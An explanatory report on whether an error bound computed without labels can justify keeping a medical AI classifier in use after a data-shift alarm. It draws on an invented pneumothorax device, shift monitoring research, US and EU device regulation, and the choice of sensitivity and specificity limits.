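# Whether an error bound computed without labels can justify keeping a medical AI device in use after a shift alarm

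## The decision that follows a shift alarm

A medical AI classifier sorts patient data, such as a chest radiograph, into categories, such as "disease present" and "disease absent". Before release, the manufacturer validates the classifier on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. That count holds for patients and images like those in the validation set. Hospitals later replace scanners, change how they take images and treat different patients. *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, a research page of the US Food and Drug Administration, lists such changes as reasons a model's usefulness may differ between development and the clinic.

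Some hospitals and manufacturers run a monitor, a program that compares a device's incoming data with the data on which the manufacturer validated it. A shift alarm is the monitor's signal that recent inputs differ statistically from the validation data. Someone must then decide whether the device stays in use, often before anyone knows the true diagnoses of the recent patients. Some statistical methods compute an upper limit on the device's current error rate without those diagnoses. If the limit is low, the people deciding may be tempted to treat the shift as harmless and keep the device in use.

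### An invented device

The device in the running example is invented, and so are its numbers. It flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung) on chest radiographs. In validation, 5% of the images show the condition. Missed cases make up 1% of all images and false alarms 7%, so the total error is 8%. For every 10,000 images, that gives these counts:

| | Device flags the image | Device does not flag it | Total |
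|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No collapsed lung | 700 | 8,800 | 9,500 |

The device may stay in ordinary use only if its error rate on current patients is at most 12%. This error ceiling allows 400 more mistakes per 10,000 images than in validation. A scanner manufacturer then updates the software that turns raw X-ray measurements into images, and the monitor raises an alarm.

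The validation images are the source data, and each has a label, which is the true answer for that case. The images taken since the update are the target data, which have no labels yet.

### How the monitor works, and why labels are missing

A monitor can check a device's inputs for a shift without any diagnoses. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for chest radiograph classifiers. A neural network represented each image as 1,024 numbers, which the monitor compressed to 64. The monitor measured how far 200 recent images lay from 200 reference images, then shuffled all 400 into two random groups 999 times. It raised an alarm if the shuffled groups rarely differed as much as the real ones, because chance was then a poor explanation for the difference.

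Other monitors also track the classifier's outputs and how users respond to them. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, replayed past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products at two British hospital trusts. Their platform checked for unusual images and for changes in how often each product reported a finding and how often human readers accepted its output. At the one site with image results, it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of those had quality problems such as poor positioning. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy or test what a hospital should do after a warning. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic and note that few reports of monitoring in live use have been published.

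Error rates are harder to track because a label often requires a better test than the one the device reads. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, 2026) checked a commercial pneumothorax detector against computed tomography (CT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan. Most people who have a chest radiograph never have a CT scan as well. In other fields, the label arrives years later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026) followed women for 39 months to count the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

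The labels that do arrive may not be representative of all patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study "selective labels", where earlier decisions determine whether anyone observes an outcome. The invented device could easily produce selective labels. If doctors order CT scans mainly for patients whose images it flags, they will find its false alarms but overlook many of its misses. The device can also change the outcome itself because clinicians act on its advice, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out.

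*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, accepts that nobody can determine a device's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) in real time, and suggests that hospitals instead compare its output with the radiologist's final report. Software can now extract diagnoses from these reports automatically, but the quality of the resulting labels varies, sometimes greatly. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Puche-Sarmiento, 2026) compared report-derived labels for an enlarged heart in a large public collection with radiologists' readings of the images themselves. The report labels identified only 1% of the cases that the radiologists confirmed. This result covers one finding in one collection, and labels for collapsed lungs may be much better, but a hospital would have to check such labels before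 relying on them.

### Why an alarm does not reveal the risk to patients

An input can change without affecting a classifier's output. Badea and colleagues showed this by altering the internal representation of the images only in directions that the network's final layer cancels out, so that all 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The input monitor raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on five of the outputs raised none. The alarms were correct, since the representation had changed, but no patient would have received a different answer.

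The same team also distorted images with changes such as blur, noise and altered brightness. Across 60 combinations of classifier and distortion, the input monitor raised an alarm in 97% and the output monitor in 52%. These percentages will not carry over to a real hospital, because the distortions were artificial and both classifiers performed modestly even on undistorted test images. Real data show the same separation. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that tracking performance alone was a poor way to detect the change in inputs.

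A software update, for example, can improve one model and worsen another. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) tested models on ultrasound measurements of breast lumps from 385 patients, taken with both the old and the new version of the imaging software. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen malignant lump above a randomly chosen benign one. With the new software, one model rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and another from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The patients and the update were the same for all three, so the measurements alone could not have shown which models would improve and which would get worse.

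After a shift, a device can still rank cases well but flag too many or too few of them. When Kelly and colleagues ran their breast screening system silently at 12 sites, it ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had on older data. Yet it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The threshold had been chosen on images from years earlier and no longer suited the new ones, so the team had to raise it. Something similar could happen to the invented device. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated a scanner update that sharpened images and found a sudden, substantial change in the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

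The main question after an alarm is therefore whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the device's error above a limit set in advance. Any other shift is benign. For the invented device, a rise from 8% to 11% would be benign, though unwelcome, and a rise to 13% would be harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that warnings should be limited to harmful shifts, because alarms over benign ones cause delay and expense. Their method for telling the two apart needs at least some labels from current use.

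### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians also classify shifts by what has changed.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change in distribution, while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. A hospital starts to take more radiographs at the bedside, with patients lying down. The mix of images changes, but any particular image is as likely as before to come from a patient with a collapsed lung.
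- **Label shift:** the frequency of each diagnosis changes, while the typical appearance of each diagnosis stays the same. In flu season more patients have influenza, with the usual symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** the chance of each label given the input changes, whether or not the inputs do. A hospital adopts a broader definition of a disease, and an image that counted as healthy last month now counts as a case. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changed diagnostic criteria among the causes of declining performance.

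The categories overlap. Label shift usually brings some concept shift, because when a disease becomes more common, an ambiguous image is more likely to show it. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that real changes often fit neither of the first two patterns. For example, an epidemic can make a disease more common while mutations alter its symptoms.

The scanner update could cause more than one kind of shift. If it makes every image slightly sharper and hides nothing, the images look different but a radiologist could still learn the same things from them, so covariate shift is a fair description. But if the new processing also smooths away the faint line that marks the edge of a partly collapsed lung, some images that look healthy would belong to sick patients, which is concept shift. The monitor could raise the same alarm in both cases. If a hospital changed only its definition of the disease, the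 images would stay the same and an input monitor would not detect the change.

### Four choices

Within the limits that device law sets, the people responsible for the invented device have four options.

After a shift alarm, those responsible for the device have four options. They can **continue** ordinary use. They can **continue with restrictions**, for example by having a radiologist check every image from the updated scanner that the device did not flag, or by using the device only on other scanners. They can **collect labels** through targeted labeling, which means obtaining true answers for a chosen sample of images taken since the update to measure the error directly. Or they can **suspend** the device until they have evidence that it works. Collecting labels takes time, so it combines well with restricting or suspending the device in the meantime. Adjusting the threshold, as Kelly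 and colleagues did, is a repair, and the same four options apply to the repaired device.

Each choice can be a mistake. If the true error has risen from 8% in validation to 15%, continuing exposes patients to 700 more wrong answers per 10,000 images. If the error is still 8%, suspension deprives them of a working device, and collecting a sample of CT scans or expert readings uses money and specialists' time for little gain.

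Little guidance exists on how to choose a response to a shift alarm. In its 2025 request for public comment, the FDA asked what should trigger more intensive evaluation of a device in use and how people respond when performance falls, and it said the questions were not policy. The radiology societies suggest that a relevant change in inputs could trigger a fresh evaluation. Badea and colleagues would respond to an input alarm without any change in outputs by investigating scanner settings and data handling. They would start human review, recalibrate or return to an earlier version only with evidence from the outputs, delayed labels or a rule fixed beforehand. Their advice covers when to escalate the response, whereas a low error bound computed without labels would be a reason to scale it back.

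### Bounds and estimates

Methods that work without target labels produce either an estimate or a bound. A label-free estimate is a best guess at the device's performance on target data, with no guarantee against overstating it. A label-free bound is an upper limit on the device's error on target data. It is computed from labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and is valid with a stated confidence if its assumption holds.

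Suppose a method returns 10% for the invented device. If this is an estimate, the true error might be 7% or 14%. If it is a bound with 95% confidence, and the assumption behind it is true, the true error will exceed the bound in at most 5% of repetitions with fresh samples of images. The 95% accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the assumption is false.

The difference between an estimate and a bound matters most when the device's error is high. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) compared methods of estimating error across many shifts in image classification. The estimates were accurate on average, but they usually understated the error, and by more as the true error grew. An estimate of 10% is therefore least trustworthy when error is high, which is what the alarm is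 meant to detect. They proposed a bound as a safer alternative, but acknowledged that no method can bound error under every possible shift without assuming something about the shift.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar view on the related problem of guaranteeing that a classifier's answers are reliable for each diagnosis separately. A method without labels may be justified if someone has verified that the shift has a suitable structure, such as covariate shift. If the shift could take any form, a labeled sample can provide the guarantee, but unlabeled inputs can only show how the data have changed.

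### The question

Suppose an error bound for the invented device is below the device's 12% ceiling, and nobody has labeled any images since the scanner update. Can the bound alone justify changing the decision to "continue"?

The word "alone" excludes other support, such as a labeled study of the same update at another hospital or proof from the scanner manufacturer that the new processing preserves the signs of a collapsed lung. It also leaves open more modest uses of the bound, such as deciding which alarms to investigate first. How strong the evidence must be depends on who has the burden of proof. Even weak reassurance is enough if the device may stay in use until someone shows that it has become worse. But if the device may stay in use only once someone has shown that its error is below 12%, the bound has to prove this, and its assumption has to be credible enough to support that proof.

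## What medical device rules require after an alarm

Medical device rules make the manufacturer responsible for most of the work after a shift alarm. In both the United States and the European Union, manufacturers must collect information about their devices in use, investigate signs of trouble and report certain harms within fixed deadlines. Neither system requires a report to a regulator just because a device's inputs have changed. The main laws and regulations do not mention error bounds computed without labels, so they neither accept nor exclude them.

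The relevant texts differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers. FDA guidance explains how the agency currently reads the law, but manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA publishes discussion papers and requests for comment only to collect opinions. Technical standards are voluntary unless a regulation adopts them.

### US duties once a device is in use

Before releasing an AI device, a US manufacturer usually has to show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, through a route called 510(k). After release, much of the burden of proof moves to the FDA. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, but only after finding a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious health consequences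 or death. An input alarm falls far short of that standard, so the invented device could stay on the market after the scanner update, although its manufacturer would still have duties.

Many of these duties come from the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in February 2026 and made ISO 13485, an international standard for device companies, part of US law. The manufacturer must collect and analyze feedback from the field, use it to manage risk, and correct the causes of any failure to meet requirements. It must also evaluate every complaint and record its reasons if it decides not to investigate one. A complaint can be any message that alleges a deficiency in a released device, including poor performance.

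An automatic shift alarm is probably not a complaint, because it indicates a statistical difference rather than a fault in the device. It is still feedback from the field, so the manufacturer cannot ignore it. If a radiologist writes that the device has missed two collapsed lungs since the scanner update, that message is a complaint and the manufacturer has to evaluate it.

It is less clear whether the manufacturer must also test the device again. Under this regulation, a design change triggers verification after release, but performance can drift without any discrete change, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz is writing about generative AI, but the point applies here too because the scanner belongs to another company and the invented device's own software has not changed.

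Stricter rules apply once a patient may have been hurt, even if nobody has proved that the device caused the injury. Under part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

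These reports concern single events, so they are poorly suited to detecting a rising error rate. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. In validation, the invented device missed 100 of 500 collapsed lungs, so one more miss looks normal even if the miss rate has doubled since the scanner update. An injury that may be linked to a miss is reportable either way, but detecting the doubling would require comparing many of the device's answers with the true diagnoses.

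The reports that reach the FDA's public database also leave out important information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found that many entries were missing, vague or misleading. The database had no information on some of the main risks, such as how well a model's training and validation data represent its patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls of 5.8%. These low figures are weak evidence that the other devices worked well, because unnoticed errors go unreported. The American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to adapt its reporting system to AI problems such as unstable algorithms, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

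A manufacturer that corrects a device after an alarm may have to report the correction to the FDA under Part 806 of the same title, which covers corrections and removals. Corrections include repairs, adjustments, new labels and inspections of devices already in use. The manufacturer must report a correction within ten working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. If the manufacturer of the invented device changes the threshold because the device has been missing too many collapsed lungs, it probably has to file a report. If a manufacturer decides that a correction needs no report, it must keep a record justifying that decision.

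Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order manufacturers to collect surveillance data on certain devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. According to the think tank Paragon Health Institute (2025), the FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to use this power much more widely.

### Changes authorized in advance

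A manufacturer that wants to repair its device after a shift may need the FDA's permission. For a device on the 510(k) route, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without the delay of another submission, provided it follows the plan.

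In its final guidance on such plans for AI devices, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should also set the acceptance criteria for the tests in advance.

A plan for the invented device might cover a new threshold for images from updated scanners. The manufacturer could commit to testing the new threshold on 2,000 labeled images and releasing it only if both misses and false alarms stay under stated limits. The manufacturer would then have a fix ready to test after the alarm.

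A plan of this kind does not settle whether the unrepaired device may stay in use, because it authorizes changes to the device and continued use is not a change. The statute also requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to excuse a device that needs repair from the start. The FDA may, however, require a plan to include notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

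Neither the statute nor the guidance forbids a manufacturer from including a label-free bound among the plan's acceptance criteria. But the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they will establish the true answers for their test data, which implies that it expects labels. A manufacturer that proposed to use no labels would have to convince the reviewers before the plan took effect.

Few manufacturers have used change control plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, of which about 28 (16.7%) reported a plan. For most of the others, a repair that significantly affects safety or effectiveness would need a new submission.

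### What the FDA has proposed and asked

The FDA's fullest advice on monitoring is still a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers AI devices from design to retirement. Under the draft, manufacturers that choose to rely on performance monitoring to control a risk should describe in their application how they will detect changes in performance and find the causes, including changes in patients or input data. They should also plan how to deliver updates or other corrective action, and how to tell users what the monitoring has found.

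This advice fits the scanner update well because it links a change in inputs to a search for its effect on performance. It does not specify an error limit, a number of labels or a statistical test. The draft had no legal effect when the FDA published it, and the final version will not bind the agency or manufacturers either. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA then made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

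The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the source of the earlier questions about triggers and responses, ranks below draft guidance. The agency published it to learn what people already do. It asked about methods in large-scale clinical use that are supported by real-world evidence, and about how organizations balance automated monitoring with expert review. It also said that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks can set a baseline but were not designed to predict behavior in a changing environment. A label-free bound could be one answer to the agency's questions, but the FDA did not mention one or state what evidence would be enough to end an investigation.

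In August 2026 the FDA published another non-binding document, a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other open-ended output, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority for the ideas in the paper. The paper does not directly concern the invented device, which only sorts images into two classes, but the part on monitoring gives an idea of the evidence the FDA has in mind.

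According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that part covers three approaches: repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and watching for drift or declining performance. Clinicians who review a sample produce something close to labels. Benchmarks have known answers too, but a benchmark assembled before the scanner update could miss the change that caused the alarm. Neither this account nor Lenz's lists a label-free bound.

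The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The quality of the monitoring evidence would then matter much more than it does now. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

It is also an open question whether monitoring should fall to hospitals, which see the patients, or to manufacturers, which know the model. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because they say developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers may be best equipped to handle the statistics, but after a scanner update, the manufacturer of the invented device would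 depend on the hospital for both the new images and the diagnoses.

### European duties

EU law gives the manufacturer more of the responsibility after release. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its device no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. One requirement is that the device performs as intended, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against its benefits. The manufacturer must keep checking that the device meets this requirement.

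Article 83 requires the manufacturer to have a system that actively collects and analyzes data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. The manufacturer must use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks, and if it finds that corrective action is necessary, it must take that action and inform the authorities. Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan, which under Annex III must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefit and risk. Articles 85 and 86 require periodic reports. For the classes that normally cover diagnostic software, these are due at least every two years in the lowest class and at least every year in the higher ones.

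The manufacturer of the hypothetical device could choose total error as an indicator and set its threshold at 12%. The regulation would require the manufacturer to have indicators and thresholds but lets it choose them, subject to review. The regulation also does not specify how to measure an indicator when labels are missing.

Article 87 normally requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if the incident involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it. But this duty applies only after someone has become aware of a possible incident, and an unexplained shift in the images does not by itself count as one under the rule.

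Article 88, on trend reporting, is the provision most relevant to a rising error rate. The regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose patients to unacceptable risk. They must compare the observed frequency with the frequency they predicted in their technical documentation.

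Suppose the documentation for the invented device lists an expected 700 false alarms per 10,000 images, and the hospital finds 1,100 after the scanner update. The increase could be a reportable trend if it delays care for other patients. But to count false alarms, the hospital must know which flagged patients did not have a collapsed lung. Neither the input alarm nor a label-free bound provides that count, although a bound may put an upper limit on it.

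The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical AI devices that need an outside conformity assessment under device law. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. A medical device manufacturer can build this into the surveillance it already carries out. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is one of the few provisions that link suspicion directly to suspension, but it does not specify how strong the suspicion must be or whether a shift alarm would be enough.

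These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Separately, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a list of products to which most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. Until the duties apply, a hospital in the EU has to rely on device law, national rules and its own procedures when deciding whether to suspend a device.

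### Risk that new information may have changed

Manufacturers in both systems commonly use ISO 14971 to manage risk. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognizes it and the EU accepts its European version as one way to meet parts of the Medical Device Regulation. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

The standard requires the manufacturer to collect information after the device is released and review whether it could matter for safety. The review should establish whether there is a hazard nobody had recognized, whether a risk that used to be acceptable no longer is, and whether the device's benefits still outweigh its remaining risk. If the information is relevant to safety, the manufacturer must decide whether to reassess the risks and whether to act on devices already in use, and record its decisions.

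After a scanner update, the device may miss collapsed lungs more often, which would raise the probability of harm in the risk calculation but not its severity. The manufacturer presumably based its estimate of harm on the miss rate found in validation. The alarm means that rate comes from images unlike those the device now reads, which does not prove it wrong but is a good reason to review it.

A label-free bound could be part of the review. If the manufacturer trusts the bound's assumption, it has a limit on how far total error can have risen. If it doesn't trust the assumption, the probability of harm may be impossible to estimate for the time being. ISO 14971 then requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use them when it evaluates and controls the risk, so a missing probability is no reason to treat the risk as low. For the invented device, the list would include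 a patient whose collapsed lung gets worse because nobody noticed it.

The standard requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk in a plan, but prescribes no statistical method for deciding whether new evidence meets them. A manufacturer could follow the standard and still choose a weak test, for example one that presumes the device is fine until the data show otherwise.

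### How much surveillance takes place

There is often little sign of a plan to collect the labels that would answer such questions. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), for which Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. They found a prospective study for surveillance after release in 9.0% of cases, or about 62 devices.

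The original finding is thus narrower than the later wording. The 9% is best read as the share of devices whose public record showed a prospective study. It does not mean that the other 91% had no monitoring, because a manufacturer's surveillance plan may not appear in the FDA's public summary and need not include a prospective study. The figure is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a label-free bound with real labels soon after an alarm.

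*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of these had no continuous way to detect drift. Voluntary guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI includes ongoing quality monitoring among its seven elements, as ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes.

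The FDA is now funding a larger effort to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, under a contract that ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced in December 2026. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work about two weeks earlier, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help design a way to measure performance over time and had already begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network. He also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a tool fails.

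Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, that the results will feed public dashboards, and that recruitment will continue until March 2027. The project may eventually show how a device behaved at other hospitals after a similar scanner update, which would either support a bound or give reason to distrust it. But the project creates no new duty for manufacturers, and its results will come too late for an alarm today.

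### Where a bound could enter the file

The table separates binding texts from non-binding ones. None of the laws, regulations and standards in it mentions label-free error bounds, so the last column shows where a manufacturer might try to use one.

| Text | Force | What calls for action | Possible use of a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quality system regulation | Binding | Feedback, complaints, failures to meet requirements | Part of an investigation |
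| US adverse event reporting (part 803) | Binding | A possible link to death or serious injury, or a dangerous malfunction | Little or none |
| US corrections and removals (part 806) | Binding | Action on devices in use | Part of a recorded reason for not reporting |
| US change control plans (section 515C) | Optional, but binding once a manufacturer relies on one | A planned change | An acceptance criterion, if the FDA agrees |
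| EU Medical Device Regulation, Articles 83 to 88 | Binding | Surveillance data, incidents, adverse trends | Part of a reassessment of benefit and risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding from August 2028 if medical devices remain covered | Performance data throughout the system's life | Part of a check on compliance |
| ISO 14971 | Voluntary | Information that may matter for safety | Part of a new risk estimate |
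| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | Not binding | Changes in performance and their causes | Part of a proposed monitoring plan |
| FDA request for comment and discussion paper | Not guidance | Nothing | None |

An error bound is least useful when a duty concerns one patient. Suppose a hospital reports that the invented device missed a collapsed lung after the scanner update and that the patient needed emergency treatment. Part 803 excuses the manufacturer from reporting only if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person to conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. A 10% bound on the error across all images does not provide that information, because it allows up to 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 images, and this patient's case could be one of them.

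The bound is more useful when a manufacturer has to judge a whole group of patients, as in a new risk estimate under ISO 14971 or a reassessment under Article 83. The manufacturer can then put forward any relevant evidence, and a reviewer can reject it. The rules neither approve nor ban the method, so the two have to argue about whether the bound's assumption is believable for this scanner update.

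They would also have to agree on what the bound should be compared with. The rules require manufacturers to control risk and, in the EU, to set thresholds, but do not specify an acceptable error rate. The manufacturer of the invented device chose its 12% ceiling. That ceiling counts a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm equally, and a reviewer concerned with harm to patients would have good reason to question this.

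## Choosing which error must stay low, and by how much

The 12% ceiling counts both missed cases and false alarms, so a bound on total error can be correct and fall below the ceiling even when the device has stopped detecting collapsed lungs.

### How a useless device can meet the ceiling

Suppose the new scanner software hides the signs the device relies on. The device now misses all 500 collapsed lungs in every 10,000 images, while its false alarms stay at 700. Its total error is 5% + 7% = 12%, which still meets the ceiling, and a device that never flagged any image would have a total error of only 5%.

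| Per 10,000 images | Missed cases | False alarms | Total error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device in validation | 100 | 700 | 8% | 80% |
| Device that misses every case | 500 | 700 | 12% | 0% |
| Device that never flags an image | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0% |

The general rule follows from how total error is built up. Prevalence is the share of images that show the disease, and the false alarm share is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all images. Then:

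total error = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + false alarm share

If total error is at most some ceiling, it follows that:

sensitivity ≥ 1 − (ceiling − false alarm share) ÷ prevalence

When the ceiling is at least as high as the prevalence plus the false alarm share, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the ceiling cannot exclude a sensitivity of zero. For the invented device, that sum is 12%, which is also the ceiling its manufacturer chose.

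Even if a method returns a smaller error bound of 10%, the device could be missing every case. If false alarms still make up 7% of images, the device misses at most 3%, so its sensitivity is at least 40%, half of what it was in validation. But the false alarm rate can't be checked without labels, and if it has fallen to 5%, a device that misses every case has a total error of exactly 10%. To rule out zero sensitivity whatever the false alarm rate, the bound would have to be below 5%, and the device's error was 8% even in validation.

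The hospital can count flagged images without labels, which narrows the possible combinations of missed cases and false alarms. The device flagged 11% of images in validation and would flag only 7% if it missed every case, so a monitor on its outputs might detect the change. However, the number of flags would also fall if fewer patients had the disease. Sensitivity can also fall while the number of flags stays the same. If the device still flags 11% of images and prevalence is still 5%, a total error of 12% could mean 200 cases caught, 300 missed and 900 false alarms, which is a sensitivity of 40%.

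Real data sets can be even more lopsided. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) used skin images from several institutions. In one collection, 99% of the 4,365 images showed ordinary moles. A classifier that called everything a mole would have a total error of 1% there but miss all 34 melanomas. In another collection, 31% of the images showed melanoma. The same ceiling on total error would therefore give very different protection at the two sites.

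### Separate limits for separate harms

The obvious remedy is to set one limit for sensitivity and another for specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom the device leaves unflagged. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that these are the most common measures for yes-or-no classifiers because they tend not to depend on how common the disease is. Their example is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Its manufacturer used both as primary measures and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%.

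Feng and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether a manufacturer may update a classifier. The new version must not be worse than the old one by more than a set margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. After a shift alarm, only the first condition makes sense, since nobody has tried to improve the device.

In validation, the invented device had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92.6%. Suppose its manufacturer now requires a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 90%. At 5% prevalence, these limits allow up to 125 missed cases and 950 false alarms per 10,000 images, a total error of 10.75%. Any device that meets both limits is therefore under the 12% ceiling, but a device can also be under the ceiling while failing one or both limits.

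A bound on total error could hardly ever show that sensitivity is at least 75%, because missed cases would have to be at most 1.25% of images. Even if someone could prove that false alarms were still at least 7% of images, the bound would have to be 8.25% or lower. That is a quarter of a percentage point above the validation error, and this margin would have to cover both real deterioration and statistical uncertainty.

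Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the device works badly. Suppose a tenth of the collapsed lungs appear on bedside radiographs, and the device's sensitivity falls to 50% on these but stays at 80% on the rest. Overall sensitivity is then 77%, which passes. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring performance in each subgroup to guarantee a minimum for each. The same applies to hospitals and scanner models, although small groups take longer to supply enough labeled cases.

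A subgroup's limit should reflect how hard its cases are. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, sensitivity was 80.5% overall but 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts. Radiologists working without AI reached 60% in those women. A uniform minimum of 75% would have ruled out AI for these women, even though it raised sensitivity by 11 points.

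A device that shows doctors a probability also needs a limit on calibration error. Its scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images with a score of 30% show the disease. Suppose collapsed lungs rise from 5% to 10% of images but look the same as before. An image that was correctly scored at 50% should now score about 68%, but the device still gives it 50%. If a hospital orders an urgent CT scan for scores above 60%, this patient will not get one, even though the device's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The invented device shows only a flag, so its manufacturer does not need this limit.

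### How large a loss is acceptable

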